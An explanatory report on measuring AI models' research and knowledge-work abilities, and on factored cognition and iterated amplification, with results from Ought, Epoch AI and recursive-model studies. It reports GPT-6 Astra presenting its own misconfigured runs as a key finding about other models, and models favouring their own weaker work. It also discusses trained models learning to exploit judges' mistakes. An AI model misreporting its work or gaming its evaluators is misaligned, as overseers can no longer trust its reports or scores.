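If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reached the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took all 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

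GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5, the best model, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per run compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up, so most of the recent gain in the multiplier has come from reaching good results sooner.

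TasteVal leaves out much of what made the agents fail in the shadow evaluations. The models did not have to choose a problem or decide what would count as solving it. After each experiment, they could see a score that closely matched the final score. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, so a bad approach would soon be evident.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much quick feedback mattered by hiding the scores on four of the tasks. The models then had to build their own measures of progress, as researchers usually do. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, the drops are about as large as one would expect if quick feedback accounted for a good part of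 the models' earlier performance.

The models' solutions were seldom original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of them, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, and 8% changed a known method significantly. Eight tasks with a limit of 40 hours of computing may leave little room for invention.

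People and models differed more clearly in how they read their results. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied by chance from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. This did little harm in TasteVal, where the model could correct a false impression when it saw the next score. In the shadow evaluations, nothing corrected the agents when they drew large conclusions from small tests.

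### An employer's standard

Employers judge open-ended work by deciding whether to accept it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tried to apply this standard to models doing its staff's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks that staff had done, trying to get AI agents to do them. The agents failed all three. By October 2026, this had grown into a test of six models on 11 tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

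Epoch AI graded the models' work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that good work has to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back.

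In a failure similar to those in the other tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In general, the tested models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. They made basic charts well enough that Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

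Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did work as good as a contractor's on one task, the analysis of a data centre, so the verdict there depended on whether the standard was an employee or a contractor. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about letting them grade themselves.

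An employer's standard is realistic but specific to that employer. Epoch AI's staff know the house style and what the organisation has learned from earlier projects, so a capable outsider might fail some of the same criteria as the models. The scores come from about a dozen tasks at a single workplace, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of office work.

### How much depends on the yardstick

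The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge, as a buyer would, whether the model's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. According to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), the best model succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. Models did best at making sound effects and images, writing reports and organising information. They did worst when many files had to fit together, as in the plans for a house, and they also often failed at programming jobs. Their success therefore does not depend simply on whether the work is subjective or a computer can check it.

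This rise is fast partly because a job counts only if all of it is good enough. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. If the chance rises to 95%, it will meet all 20 36% of the time. A modest improvement in quality can look like a leap, and a model that gets most things right can look nearly useless. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate of any model on the individual criteria of a test built from long office projects, but met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks.

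Informal trials tend to give a more favorable picture. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the service's first issues. The post calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most work on a computer. Whether the business meets its $20,000 target will be easy to check after a year, but until then readers can judge only whether the plan looks good.

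The same model can do well on one test and poorly on another. The original authors rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers, but the model had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, and the confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.78 means it may have been as good as the best human attempts. It could improve a measurable result about as efficiently as an expert, but it could not tell when a research question needed a different approach.

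By late 2026, models matched or nearly matched experts when someone else had chosen the question and the model could quickly check its progress. They also matched experts at designing a study on paper, at least in one field. They were still worse at choosing questions, noticing that an approach had failed, and interpreting results, though skill at choosing questions is hard to measure because experts themselves disagree. Several of these findings are about models that have since been replaced, and the November scores suggest that some of the remaining gaps are shrinking fast.

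Nearly all of these tests also rely on judges who know the work well. Kirgis and colleagues relied on authors with months of experience with the question, and their team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Someone considering laser eye surgery would need an answer they could check with far less expertise and time.

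## How would a hard question be answered by splitting it into easier ones?

Someone who cannot judge an answer to "Should I have laser eye surgery?" may still be able to judge answers to smaller questions that bear on it. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions that are easier to answer or check. In talks in spring 2018, Stuhlmüller proposed taking this much further than people usually do, until each piece of work took one person a few minutes and required almost no knowledge of the rest. Ought calls this way of solving problems factored cognition.

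### A workspace for each question

In Stuhlmüller's design, each question has its own workspace, a page where one person works on it. That person can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask a subquestion. A subquestion opens a new workspace, where a different person has the same three options. That person can ask further subquestions, so the workspaces form a tree with the original question at its root.

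People in different workspaces cannot talk to one another or read one another's notes. They see only the question they receive and the answers to their own subquestions, and each person has a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. These restrictions make the work awkward, but they produce a written record of reasoning that researchers can examine and a model can learn to imitate. Someone who thinks about a problem for a month builds up impressions that nobody else can inspect. With short time limits and only written messages, the workspaces record all the reasoning except what each person already knew or did in their head during those few minutes.

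A budget controls the size of the tree. Someone who starts with 100 units might give 60 to a subquestion about complications and 30 to one about cost, and keep the rest for later. The people who receive those subquestions divide their own shares in the same way. A bigger budget allows more subquestions, and Stuhlmüller hoped that answers would keep improving as the budget grew.

Some questions are about things too large to fit in a message, such as a whole novel. Stuhlmüller's solution was the pointer, a short reference to a larger object that the recipient can open when needed. Answers can contain pointers too, so a helper can return a long essay without filling the asker's page. Pointers also let people process material they never read. For example, someone with a pointer to a list of a thousand patients' accounts could have others answer the same subquestion about each one.

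### The surgery question as a tree

Ought used the choice between surgery and glasses to show how the questions would fit together:

- Should I have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
  - Which factors should I consider?
    - Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?
    - Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?
  - How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
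  - Given those comparisons, what should I decide?

Suppose one expert says the Reddit posts discuss appearance, cost and the risk of complications, while another says they discuss fraud and cancer. The person can read ten posts and see who is right. One level up, they choose between a list of factors that begins with fraud and mutations and one that begins with appearance and effectiveness. They could not easily do this alone, but once they have reliable accounts of the posts and the trial, they can see which list fits them better. The chosen list then supports the comparison between surgery and glasses, and that comparison supports the decision.

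The person has to write their own circumstances into the subquestions. If they often drive at night, they should mention that in a subquestion about halos around lights, because the helper who receives it knows nothing else about them.

Splitting the question doesn't remove all of the difficulty, because someone still has to judge whether ten posts and one trial cover everything that matters. People who post about their surgery may not be typical patients, and a recent trial can't show how eyes change over twelve years. A list of factors could therefore match its sources exactly and still leave out the one that matters most to this person.

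### Producing answers and judging them

People can use a tree like this to produce an answer or to judge one. To produce an answer, helpers at the bottom write replies, and the people above combine them level by level up to the root. In factored evaluation, experts supply competing answers, and the people in the workspaces only have to judge which is better. A judge who sees "yes" and "no" might ask for the best argument that the first answer is better, and then ask how strong that argument is. The experts give competing answers to these subquestions too. A new judge, who sees only one subquestion and its answers, chooses between them or asks a simpler subquestion.

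Factored evaluation requires less of the people in the tree, because an expert can reach an answer in any way. A surgeon might advise against the operation on a hunch and work out the reasons afterwards, as long as judges can check those reasons piece by piece. However, choosing between two answers cannot add anything that both leave out, so if neither expert mentions contact lenses, the judges may never consider them. Judges can save effort by examining only the points the experts disagree on, and a debate saves more by following a single branch of the tree.

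### Amplification and distillation

The number of workspaces grows quickly with the depth of the tree. If every question leads to three subquestions, a tree with five levels below the root has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 workspaces, and one with twenty levels has more than five billion. Christiano's solution was to train a model to do the work of whole branches, so that nobody has to build the full tree.

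Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method as a loop involving a human, H, and a model, X:

1. Amplification: the human receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, and writes an answer using the replies.
2. Distillation: training adjusts the model to give that answer directly, without asking subquestions.
3. The improved model takes the place of the old one, and the loop begins again.

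In symbols, if $X_t$ is the model after t rounds,

$$X_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_t)\big)$$

At first the model's replies are random, so the human ignores them and answers only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. It might learn to list the factors in one Reddit post. The human can then answer a question about ten posts by asking the model about each one and combining the lists, and the model learns to answer that question in one step. After five rounds, the model has learned from something like a five-level tree of questions, though each training example required only one human and a few calls to the model.

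According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), this works only if people can split a task into smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. For instance, they could split the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts might be deciding whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

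*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used a neural network's guesses to guide a search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the network could alone, and the network then learned to predict the search's result. The rules of Go also provided a final score for each game. Amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the human splits questions and combines the replies.

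This makes the method a candidate for open-ended questions. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a city's public transport, where data on how such systems turn out would take ten years to arrive. Separate branches cover usefulness, cost and risks. Further down, someone has to decide how to weigh present costs against future ones, which depends on values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model could learn people's values from these decisions as it learned to make them well.

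Having even one human work on each training question would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines the replies. This second model generates most of the examples X learns from. The human still has to provide some new demonstrations, because X's replies change as X improves.

Distillation can work by imitation or by reward. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the first version imitative amplification, in which the model copies the amplified system's answers. In the reward version, the amplified system scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to score well. Ought described factored evaluation as effectively the same as the reward version. A model trained on scores may find good answers that nobody in the tree would have thought of, but it may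 also learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. A model that only imitates has no score to exploit, but it also has no incentive to do better than the system it copies.

Both versions discard the tree after training. Christiano and colleagues note that the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the tree. Working without the tree makes the model fast and lets it treat a problem as a whole, but it also removes the written steps that made factored cognition attractive. Stuhlmüller thought researchers might have to examine the model's inner workings to confirm that it had learned to do what the tree did.

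### The idealised limit

Christiano also defined what the loop would approach if the imitation were perfect. Imagine that a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, a name that contains itself: it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H(q, M) is the human's answer to question q with the help of machine M, the definition is

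$$\text{HCH}(q) = H(q, \text{HCH})$$

Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he acknowledged it had plenty of problems. For the surgery question, that judgment is the answer the person would give if they could hand each doubt to a fresh copy of themselves, who could do the same. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, because the person's own standards apply throughout.

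A reader commenting on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) objected that many different processes, some of them strange, might satisfy its definition. Suppose Hugh answers a hard question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer. A machine that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" would then fit the definition. A budget that shrinks with every subquestion prevents this, since someone eventually has to answer without help.

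HCH would also have to be capable enough. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says the scheme assumes that at least some people are above a threshold of general ability. Anyone above it could eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as intelligent as themselves. Similarly, a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, if it has enough time and memory. But the computer is given a program that someone else wrote, whereas the people in HCH would have to work out for themselves how to solve the problem.

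### How errors add up

Even a good tree can fail if its steps are unreliable. Take the tree of 364 workspaces, and suppose that each step has a 99% chance of being right, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong step spoils the final answer. The chance that the answer is right is

$$0.99^{364} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6%. Checking helps a great deal. If three people do each step independently and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

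$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9997, \qquad 0.9997^{364} \approx 0.90$$

Three times the work raises the chance of success from 2.6% to about 90%.

The improvement depends heavily on the checkers making independent errors. Suppose that something misleads all three checkers at once in one step out of every thousand, and that their other errors remain independent and leave each checker about 99% reliable. The chance of a right answer then falls from 90% to about 64%. Checkers could easily share errors in practice. They might all trust the same flawed trial or misread an ambiguous question in the same way, and copies of one model have learned from the same text. Experts who want a high score also have a reason to look for the mistakes that checkers tend to share.

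The 2.6% figure is also too pessimistic for many questions. A helper who slightly misjudges the price of glasses probably won't change the decision about surgery, and a person who receives an absurd reply can ignore it or ask again. But in arithmetic, one wrong digit can make the whole result wrong. How quickly errors accumulate therefore depends on both the number of steps in the tree and how it combines its answers.

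### Knowledge that takes months to build

The hardest questions to split may be those that depend on knowledge built up over a long time, a case Stuhlmüller himself raised. Someone who has 15 minutes to work on an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook lacks the concepts and habits that other readers have usually acquired by solving the easier exercises before it. Some questions in theoretical physics take years of study even to understand, so it isn't clear who could split them.

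He suggested that helpers in the tree could build up the missing knowledge in writing. Some would record what each term in the textbook means and how the terms relate, and others would use pointers to consult these records. He admitted that he did not know exactly how this would work. He also noted that it resembles an older approach to AI, in which researchers tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules and largely failed. He hoped to do better because distillation would avoid the computation needed to run an enormous tree. That would help if the older approach failed because it needed too much computation, but not if people cannot put the knowledge into words.

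Language models have changed this objection. A model that has learned from thousands of textbooks brings much of their content into every workspace, however short the time limit. But it learned this content by predicting text, and no human approved the steps, so relying on it gives up some of the transparency that the workspaces provide. The model also starts each workspace without the concepts developed in other workspaces for the same problem, unless someone manages to explain them in a message.

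Some kinds of thinking may be difficult to explain. People sometimes give up on a puzzle at night and see the answer the next morning, without being able to say what changed. Fact-checkers weigh evidence using rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words. Stuhlmüller planned to test factored cognition on both puzzles and fact-checking. Longer messages would convey more information, but he expected short ones to be easier to automate and less open to some kinds of attack.

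Isolating helpers from one another causes trouble even when they can all explain what they know. Suppose the helper who is comparing costs notices that contact lenses would suit the person better than either surgery or glasses. This changes the original question, but the helper has been asked only about the costs of two options. An ordinary team would discuss the discovery together. In a tree, the helper has to realise that it matters, mention it in the reply, and hope that each person further up passes it on.

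### The comparison with real organisations

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that everyday experience already shows how badly people split intellectual work. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Companies would profit enormously if they could divide any problem among their staff, he argued, but they struggle to because few people can coordinate others and few problems divide cleanly into separate tasks. For example, he expected a business owner with legal expertise to write a better contract than an owner without it could write with a lawyer. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions.

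Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons why copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, so a task does not have to be suited to parallel work. They are trained only to answer the question they are given, which should remove office politics. Most importantly, dividing the work can be inefficient as long as it produces better results than one copy working alone. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from.

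Wentworth did not think that removing politics would be enough. He had worked at start-ups where about twenty people wanted the same thing and still had coordination problems. He also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. A helper far down might ignore the assigned question and reply with a persuasive argument that the person at the root urgently needs to know something else. People pass on the messages that convince them, so in an enormous tree the most convincing claims would reach the top, whether or not they were true. If he is right, the errors near the root would be far from random, and adding more helpers could make them worse.

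Several of Wentworth's readers thought the comparison with companies was unfair. Much of the economic theory of why organisations are inefficient assumes that their members have different interests, which copies of one model might not have. Developers could also teach one model an elaborate system for working together and then copy the model, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point about training, but replied that a method relying on such a system should make that system its main focus and test it on people first.

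A 10% improvement from amplification may not be enough, because distillation is imperfect and loses some of what amplification gained. If amplification makes answers 10% better and the trained model retains 95% of their quality, each round ends with a gain of 4.5%. If the model retains only 90%, each round ends 1% worse than it began. The gains also have to continue as the questions get harder. Ten copies may do better than one on easy questions but no better on hard ones, in which case the loop would stop improving where people most need help.

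Wentworth agreed that people can divide some kinds of work extremely well, as factories and markets show. But he claimed that a general method requires nearly every part of a problem to divide well, and that one part that doesn't can spoil the result. This objection is stronger against producing answers than against judging them, since judges can rely on experts for the parts that nobody knows how to split.

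### Asking how to split the question

Stuhlmüller's main reply to doubts about decomposition was that people can use the tree to decide how to split a question. The first subquestion might be "What approach should we take to this problem?" The next would ask someone to carry out the recommended approach. With a small budget, the first answer might be an obvious list of pros and cons. With a large one, many helpers could study how people have made similar choices, compare several approaches, and recommend something the person at the root would never have considered. People can also ask how best to look for an approach, and give that question its own budget.

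This makes the method much more flexible than the surgery tree suggests. Several of the objections assume that someone must see the right split immediately, which isn't necessary if choosing the split is itself a task for the tree. But the question of how to split a problem may be just as hard to divide as the problem itself. If a surgeon needs years of experience to recognise what matters in an unusual case, a group of people with 15 minutes each will not necessarily recognise it by first discussing how to proceed. Stuhlmüller later conceded that his simple examples were somewhat misleading. To solve problems far beyond their own abilities, the people in the tree would in effect have to specify general procedures for learning and using new concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right.

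### What recursion can compute

A mathematical result in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that short workspaces are not themselves the obstacle. It concerns a language model that can call itself. A call pauses the model's current work and opens a fresh context, the text the model can read at one time, containing only a subproblem. When the model finishes the subproblem, it returns the answer to the paused context and deletes the working. This closely resembles a tree of workspaces, with context length measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words a model reads.

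Their main theorem concerns problems of length n and contexts whose length is limited to about S(n), which has to be at least n:

$$\text{TIME}\big(2^{O(S(n))}\big) \subseteq \text{RM}\big(O(S(n)), \infty, \infty\big)$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length about S(n), if there is no limit on how deeply calls can nest or how much text the model writes in total. The O means that constant factors are ignored. By the theorem, the set on the right includes every problem in the set on the left.

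Take a computation of a trillion steps, which is about 2 to the power of 40. A model that writes out every step in one context could need about a trillion tokens. A recursive model needs only enough room in each context for the problem itself and a small multiple of 40 tokens, to keep track of which step and which part of the computer's memory it is working on. Roughly speaking, it can ask what one part of the memory holds after a given step, and find out by asking about the step before. Yang and colleagues compared this with other ways of using a limited context:

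| How the model works | What it can solve with contexts of about length S |
|---|---|
| Writes everything in one context | Problems that take S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Summarises and deletes earlier work | Problems that need about S units of memory |
| Calls itself, to a fixed depth | At least the problems that summarising can solve, and no more if the context limit stays the same |
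| Calls itself, to any depth | Problems that take a number of steps exponential in S |

They also proved that more elaborate systems of agents cannot do better than the one in the last row with the same limit on context. The method's power therefore comes from depth, and a manager with a single layer of assistants gains no more than someone who keeps good summaries.

The theorem has practical limits. Each context has to hold the whole problem, so recursion does not help a model find a fact in a document too long for it to read. The depth may grow exponentially, and a model that doesn't store earlier answers may have to work them out repeatedly. The proof also assumes that every step is correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread from one subproblem to the next, as they can in any long chain of reasoning, but note that deleting the working at least keeps mistakes in it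 away from other subproblems. A wrong answer still goes back to the context that created the subproblem.

More importantly, the theorem starts with a problem that some program can already solve, and derives the split from that program. Nobody has a program that decides whether a particular person should have eye surgery. When Yang and colleagues trained models to use recursion, they used splits generated by programs that solve the problems exactly. Stuhlmüller similarly argued in 2018 that people in workspaces can carry out any algorithm, so if they fail, it will be because they could not come up with the right one in short pieces of work.

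## What happened when people and models tried splitting questions?

Ought tested the idea on people before trying it with language models. In an experiment it published in January 2020, judges had to decide, without reading a set of film reviews, whether claims about them were true. Each judge saw only one step of the argument for a claim, so the experiment tested factored evaluation.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

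Each trial began with a film review by Roger Ebert. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to argue for the claim, even if it was false. A tree of depth 1 supported the claim with quotes from the review, while a tree of depth 2 supported it with subclaims, each backed by quotes. A second expert who had read the review added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

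Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile, which it could set low to give more weight to the doubters. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if this figure was above a set threshold, and a claim passed only if every step did. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and this rule makes it hard for false claims to pass. But a true claim can also fail because of one badly judged step.

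Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges worked from | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
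| The claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

At depth 2 the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the arguments helped, but not by much.

Even this modest result probably overstates how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. The best settings at depth 2 took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and set the threshold at 23%, so a single sceptical judge could usually cause a claim to be rejected. Ought reported accuracies of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67 for three other settings. The experiment also did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, because the difference was about two claims in fifty and some judges at depth 2 had more text to work from.

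One of the failures shows what a judge can miss by working on a single step. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political view of Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to support the claim. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics, and none of the subclaims contradicted this. The judges didn't notice the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and no sentence in it stated what the argument had left out.

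Judges often overlooked missing evidence. With one of the middling settings, they did so in eight of the nine cases where they accepted a false claim.

Other claims failed because the relevant context was spread across the review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant that these young adults were immature. Someone with the whole review could work this out from details such as a character's college degree, but it was hard to show in a 200-character rebuttal. Ought suggested letting people write rebuttals as separate claims, and using larger trees with simpler steps. Both changes seem sensible, but Ought had not tried either when it published the results.

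### Summaries of whole books

By 2021 language models could do some of the work that Ought had given to people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 models to summarise novels. The models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Its input could also include summaries of earlier parts, to help with continuity.

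This was a practical version of amplification, and Christiano was one of the authors. People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and their choices trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the summariser to score well with the reward model. People judged each summary only against the text it was directly based on, which might be a passage or a set of shorter summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much.

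For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 of the most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, and more than 15% received 5. Human summaries sometimes got these ratings too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

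Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a woman for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with clues that only become important later, as in a mystery, and with a growing love or resentment that shows only in small details. A good summary of each chapter might omit all of those details, and the summary of the book would miss one of its main themes.

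Errors also built up on the way to the top of the tree. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the individual steps, and training on the full tree worked no better than training on its first branch.

### Ought's move to language models

Elicit, Ought's tool for researchers, also relied on language models. Ought built it in 2021 from small tasks such as searching, summarising and classifying, because it wanted people to be able to check how the system reached an answer. In October 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free tool for building programs out of many language model calls. ICE records the input and output of every call and displays the calls as a tree, so a developer who finds a wrong answer can trace it to the step that caused it.

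*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used ICE to improve Elicit. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers for which people have already written correct answers, finds the step that fails most often, and splits or rewrites that step. The developer then repeats the process.

One test asked whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method picked one paragraph of the paper as the most relevant and had a model answer from that paragraph alone. It correctly determined whether there was a placebo in 71% of cases and correctly described the placebo in 25%. Its mistakes usually came from choosing the wrong paragraph.

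The new version imitated how the researchers read a trial. It listed the groups of participants and asked whether any had received a placebo. It also asked the same question about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98% for detecting a placebo and 65% for describing it, though the second figure comes from only 20 trials. When Reppert and colleagues looked at the records in ICE, they found that nearly all the improvement in detection came from asking about every paragraph rather than from the steps modelled on expert reasoning.

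The researchers also wrote a program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It was right about whether there was a placebo 94% of the time, almost as often as the new version, but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time. Splitting the question was therefore most useful where the answer was scattered across the paper and its wording varied.

Accuracy also rose on the other tests, from 53% to 70% on questions about how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing research. Not all of this came from splitting. Better selection of paragraphs raised the scores to 61% and 55%, and the rest came from showing the model examples of good answers. The developers also had the correct answers throughout, so they could see which steps to fix. They could not have refined a split this way for a question without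 an answer key.

### How accurate is Elicit?

Elicit now divides a systematic review, which tries to find and combine all the good evidence on a question, into stages. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, describe how it finds the 500 papers that seem most relevant and proposes criteria for including them, which the user can change. It then checks every paper against every criterion and shows the results in a table. A paper's score depends on how many criteria it meets and how important those criteria are, and papers above a cut-off go into the review. Elicit can also extract data from the papers and draft the review. The user can overrule it at any point.

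Lau and Golder tested Elicit's search and screening in February and March 2025 against four published health reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies on average, while the original searches had found 94.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the original searches, because the list of relevant studies was made up of those they had found plus eleven that only Elicit found. But about 42% of the papers Elicit chose belonged in the review, compared with about 8% of those that people had to screen after the original searches.

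Their figures also show that Elicit lost most of the missing studies before screening. Across the four reviews, it missed 125 studies that the original authors had included. It rejected 34 of these during screening, but the other 91 never reached that stage because they were not among the 500 papers. At least 76 of the 91 were in the database that Elicit searches. The detailed table made the screening easy to inspect, but Lau and Golder found the earlier step less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search.

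Tests of data extraction have produced conflicting results. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 test in which Elicit extracted three items from each of 30 articles. Its precision and recall were both 92%, about the same as ChatGPT's. It made no serious errors on study design or participants, but it was right only 77% of the time about the result that mattered to the particular review. In four of the 90 extractions it gave incorrect data, including figures that did not appear in the article.

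In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, which covers four glaucoma reviews, 51% of Elicit's 1,274 answers were fully accurate, 22% were missing and 12% were wrong. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit extracted the same information as a human reviewer in 21% of cases and more in 29%. In the other half, its data matched only partly or differed. Helms Andersen and colleagues had refined their instructions over four rounds on sample articles, which may explain part of the gap between these results and the 92%.

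These tests are too old to establish how accurate Elicit is in late 2026, but they support using it alongside people. Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest that such a tool could replace the second of the two people who normally extract data, with a person resolving any disagreements. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review about people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract the data and then had one of three reviewers check all of it.

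### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the work, which people had decided in Elicit and the book summaries. Their system stores a long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model sees only the question and basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself or to a cheaper model. The code collects the replies, and the model can read some of them and try another approach before it answers. Because the text stays outside the model, no single context has to hold it all, unlike in the recursive models that Yang and colleagues analysed.

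Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. The table gives scores out of 100. In the second column, the model could write code but not call other models. In the third, it could call models that worked directly on the pieces. In the last, those models could make their own calls, up to three levels deep.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only | One level of calls | Three levels |
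|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer research questions from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
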